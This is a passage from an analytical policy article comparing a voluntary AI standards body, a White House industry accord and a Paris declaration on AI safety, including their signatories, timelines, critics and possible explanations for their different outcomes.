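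Attendance was again a poor guide to who would sign. Of the eight visiting leaders, those of Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed for their countries, while Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone did not sign. Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. Britain said it would put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

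### Comparing the three

| | Standards body | White House accord | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Talks began before 12 September; no launch known by early December | Under ten days from idea to signature, by one account; first deadlines 65 days later | Text published on the day of the meeting; length of preparation unknown |
| Specificity | Plans detailed standards, but none are public | Has dates, but no common tests | Calls for common tests, but has no dates |
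| Coverage | Three founders; Meta and many open-source developers probably outside the first round | Six American companies, including Meta and xAI | Six governments and at least seven companies, but not Google, Meta or the United States |
| Implementation | Not known to have begun | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No timetable or sanctions |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers in all three. Google joined the two American efforts but not the Paris declaration, and Microsoft joined only the declaration. A company's absence from one text therefore doesn't show that it rejects common safety rules in general. It may object to particular terms, prefer a forum where it has more influence, or not have been invited.

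The difference in speed is weak evidence about the effect of private talks, since the accord also seems to have begun with a private conversation. A pledge needs only a text and signatures, while a standards body also needs money, staff, membership rules and a way to settle disputes, most of which its founders have to decide before it opens. A fairer test would compare how long each group takes to agree on one detailed standard, such as how soon a company must report an incident, but neither group is known to have produced one.

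The accord covers more companies than the standards body, at least among the largest American developers, and its implementation is further along. The standards body's work might become more specific than the accord, because three companies that already want common tests have fewer objections to settle than six. The body would then have to persuade companies that had no part in writing its standards to adopt them.

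### The critics and the defenders

Critics of both American efforts complain that nothing compels the companies to keep their word. Faisal noted that the accord has no clear penalties for missing a deadline, and it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. 李 reported that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was also sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public concern. The Forum already has a similar purpose.

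Critics also fear regulatory capture. This objection applies more to the standards body, whose founders would decide which models need testing and which auditors count. It is hard to reconcile with the complaint about enforcement, because voluntary rules can't do much harm to a small competitor. But the rules might become compulsory later. Corporate customers could demand a certificate, or Congress could copy the founders' standards into law, and by then the rules would already favour the companies that wrote them. The accord's mention of future laws raises the same possibility, though a small developer would probably find its four layers easier to influence now, while most of the details are missing.

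The accord also gave some signers less than they had publicly asked for. Amodei had called for coordination on the pace of development. According to Stan, Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down and called for national and international standards. Six days later Anthropic and OpenAI signed a text with no limit on pace and no common standard. They had little to lose by signing, since the accord doesn't stop them from doing more, but it gave them no assurance that their rivals would slow down with them.

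Defenders of the accord mainly argue that companies with very different views could all accept it. Hindustan Times reported that Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Meta had refused the EU's Code of Practice, so its agreement to an outside auditor is some evidence for the defenders' argument. The December deadlines give some support to Zuckerberg's description, because the companies first signed without deadlines and later accepted duties that had them.

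The accord, though, covered only part of the industry. No Chinese or European company signed it, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon. The Seoul commitments had already achieved broader coverage two years earlier, and their signatories included five of the accord's six.

Whether a weak, broad agreement is better than a strict, narrow one depends partly on whether developers can have both. Suppose three developers would each accept standards that reduce risk by 8 units, while three others would each accept no more than 3. A strict agreement among the first three reduces risk by 24 units, and a weak one among all six reduces it by 18. If all six accept the weak agreement and the first three also keep to the strict one, the total is 33. But if the weak agreement leads the first three to abandon the strict one, the total is only 18. The accord is therefore more likely to help if Anthropic, OpenAI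 and Google continue with the standards body, and it could do harm if they treat the accord as a substitute.

### Other explanations

The recent incidents probably influenced the timing more than any choice of format did. 李 wrote that events such as the Hugging Face intrusion made the work on standards more urgent. However, both American efforts followed the same incidents, so they can't explain why only one produced a signed text within days. The incidents may better explain the accord's follow-up. The visa applications gave the new task force something to act on within days of its creation, and without them it might have taken longer to press the companies for dates.

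Presidential pressure could account for more of the difference. The White House gave the accord a public ceremony with the president, but told the planners of the standards body to agree among themselves first. A chief executive who refuses to sign in front of the president risks angering him, and the government can affect a developer's business in many ways. Yet several executives attended without signing, so the president's presence alone was not enough. It is also unclear how much the companies feared regulation in September, when the draft order had stalled and Congress was making slow progress before the November elections.

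The pressure was easier to see by December. The companies were meeting a task force whose leaders run the country's intelligence services and one of its competition authorities. The task force had already warned that it would not tolerate irresponsibility. A facilitator who can't impose an outcome might have obtained fewer dates, or none. The meeting shows that an all-party session can make a vague text more specific when officials with real power attend, but not that developers would have done the same on their own.

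The accord's modest demands may also explain its success. A company that already monitors its models and has a board committee gives up little by promising to do so. The audits will be a harder test, because an auditor might find something a company would prefer to keep private or that would take months to fix. The signatories have not yet agreed on when the first audit must be complete or how much of it the public will see.
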